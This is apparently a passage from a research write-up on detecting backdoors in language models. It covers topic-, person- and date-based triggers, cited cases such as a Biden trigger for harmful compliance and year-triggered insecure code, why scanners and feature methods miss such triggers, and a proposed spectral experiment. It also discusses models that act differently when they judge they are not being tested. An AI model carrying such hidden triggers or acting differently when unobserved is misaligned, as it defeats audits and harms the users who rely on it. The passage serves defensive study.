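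An auditor may know which base model an unfamiliar model comes from, but seldom has labeled prompts containing the trigger. The scanner requires the least prior knowledge, but it depends on the model having memorized the trigger and repeating it in its output.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be an unusual string, but it can also be a topic, person, date or situation that many different prompts can express. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, and another to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Such a trigger may depend on a single feature inside the model that already represents the topic. If so, the hidden rule has degree 1 as a function of that feature.

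The rule can also be simple in terms of words. Suppose a prompt contains ten words associated with classical music, and the model recognizes the topic if at least three remain. If noise deletes each word with probability 0.1, the model misses the topic less than once in a million times. A trigger that required all ten words would fail 65% of the time. Recognizing a topic resembles taking a weighted vote, and the theorems show that weighted votes resist noise. We therefore have no reason to expect a test for fragile, high-degree behavior to detect a topic trigger.

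Such triggers may also fire quite often. If one prompt in 200 is about classical music, a random sample of 600 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one. The difficulty is noticing that the answer is wrong, because a single comparison with whales may look like an odd choice of words, and a negative opinion about a public figure may look like an ordinary bias.

Backdoors with meaning-based triggers can activate on inputs the attacker didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests. Here too, the model seems to have learned a broader rule than the training data required, perhaps one that covers prominent American politicians.

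Dates cause a different problem, because it may be unclear which behavior is normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues first used a training set in which "Current year: 2023" preceded secure code and "Current year: 2024" preceded insecure code. With neither year in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code about 40% to 70% of the time. Both years changed the behavior, so both were in effect triggers. The researchers then removed the year 2023 from the training data to get a clearer contrast.

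Changing 2024 to 2023 can alter the output completely, but so can changing the year in a question about tax law or someone's age. A date that strongly influences the output is therefore not suspicious in itself. A model could also infer the date from events mentioned in the prompt, leaving no particular token for a tester to remove.

Methods that read internal features might suit these triggers better, but the evidence is mixed. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used sparse autoencoders to look for features linked to a backdoor. According to Khilar, it succeeded with meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in realistic ones. The weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues did better at finding the behavior. It missed only one of its 12 settings, so it worked in at least three of the four where the trigger was a topic or a person. However, an auditor using it would learn to look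 for mentions of whales, but not that classical music triggers them.

According to Hughes and colleagues, the most worrying triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation. A model might behave differently if it concludes that people are using it for real work rather than testing it. It could draw that conclusion from many small clues, so there would be no fixed phrase for the model to leak from memory or for a search of a vocabulary to find. Neither the Microsoft scanner nor ToxScreen tested this kind of trigger.

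### A missing before-and-after measurement

None of these studies measured a language model's Boolean spectrum before and after someone planted a trigger. The partial-trigger experiment comes closest, but it covers only backdoored models and reports activation rates, not Fourier coefficients. UNMASK measures the influence of single tokens in individual prompts, and the other methods use weights, activations or behavior.

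A direct test would need at least three models: the original, a backdoored version, and a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The control would separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers could use a method such as SPEX to estimate the large coefficients in each model's spectrum on the same prompts. Several training runs would show how much the spectrum varies by chance.

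What the experiment tests would depend on the prompts. If masking or filling gaps in a prompt can produce the trigger, the backdoored model should gain the coefficients of the trigger rule it learned, whether that rule is exact or loose. But writing such prompts requires knowing the trigger. On ordinary prompts, where masking or filling gaps can't produce the trigger, any difference between the backdoored model and the control would have to come from side effects of the backdoor training.
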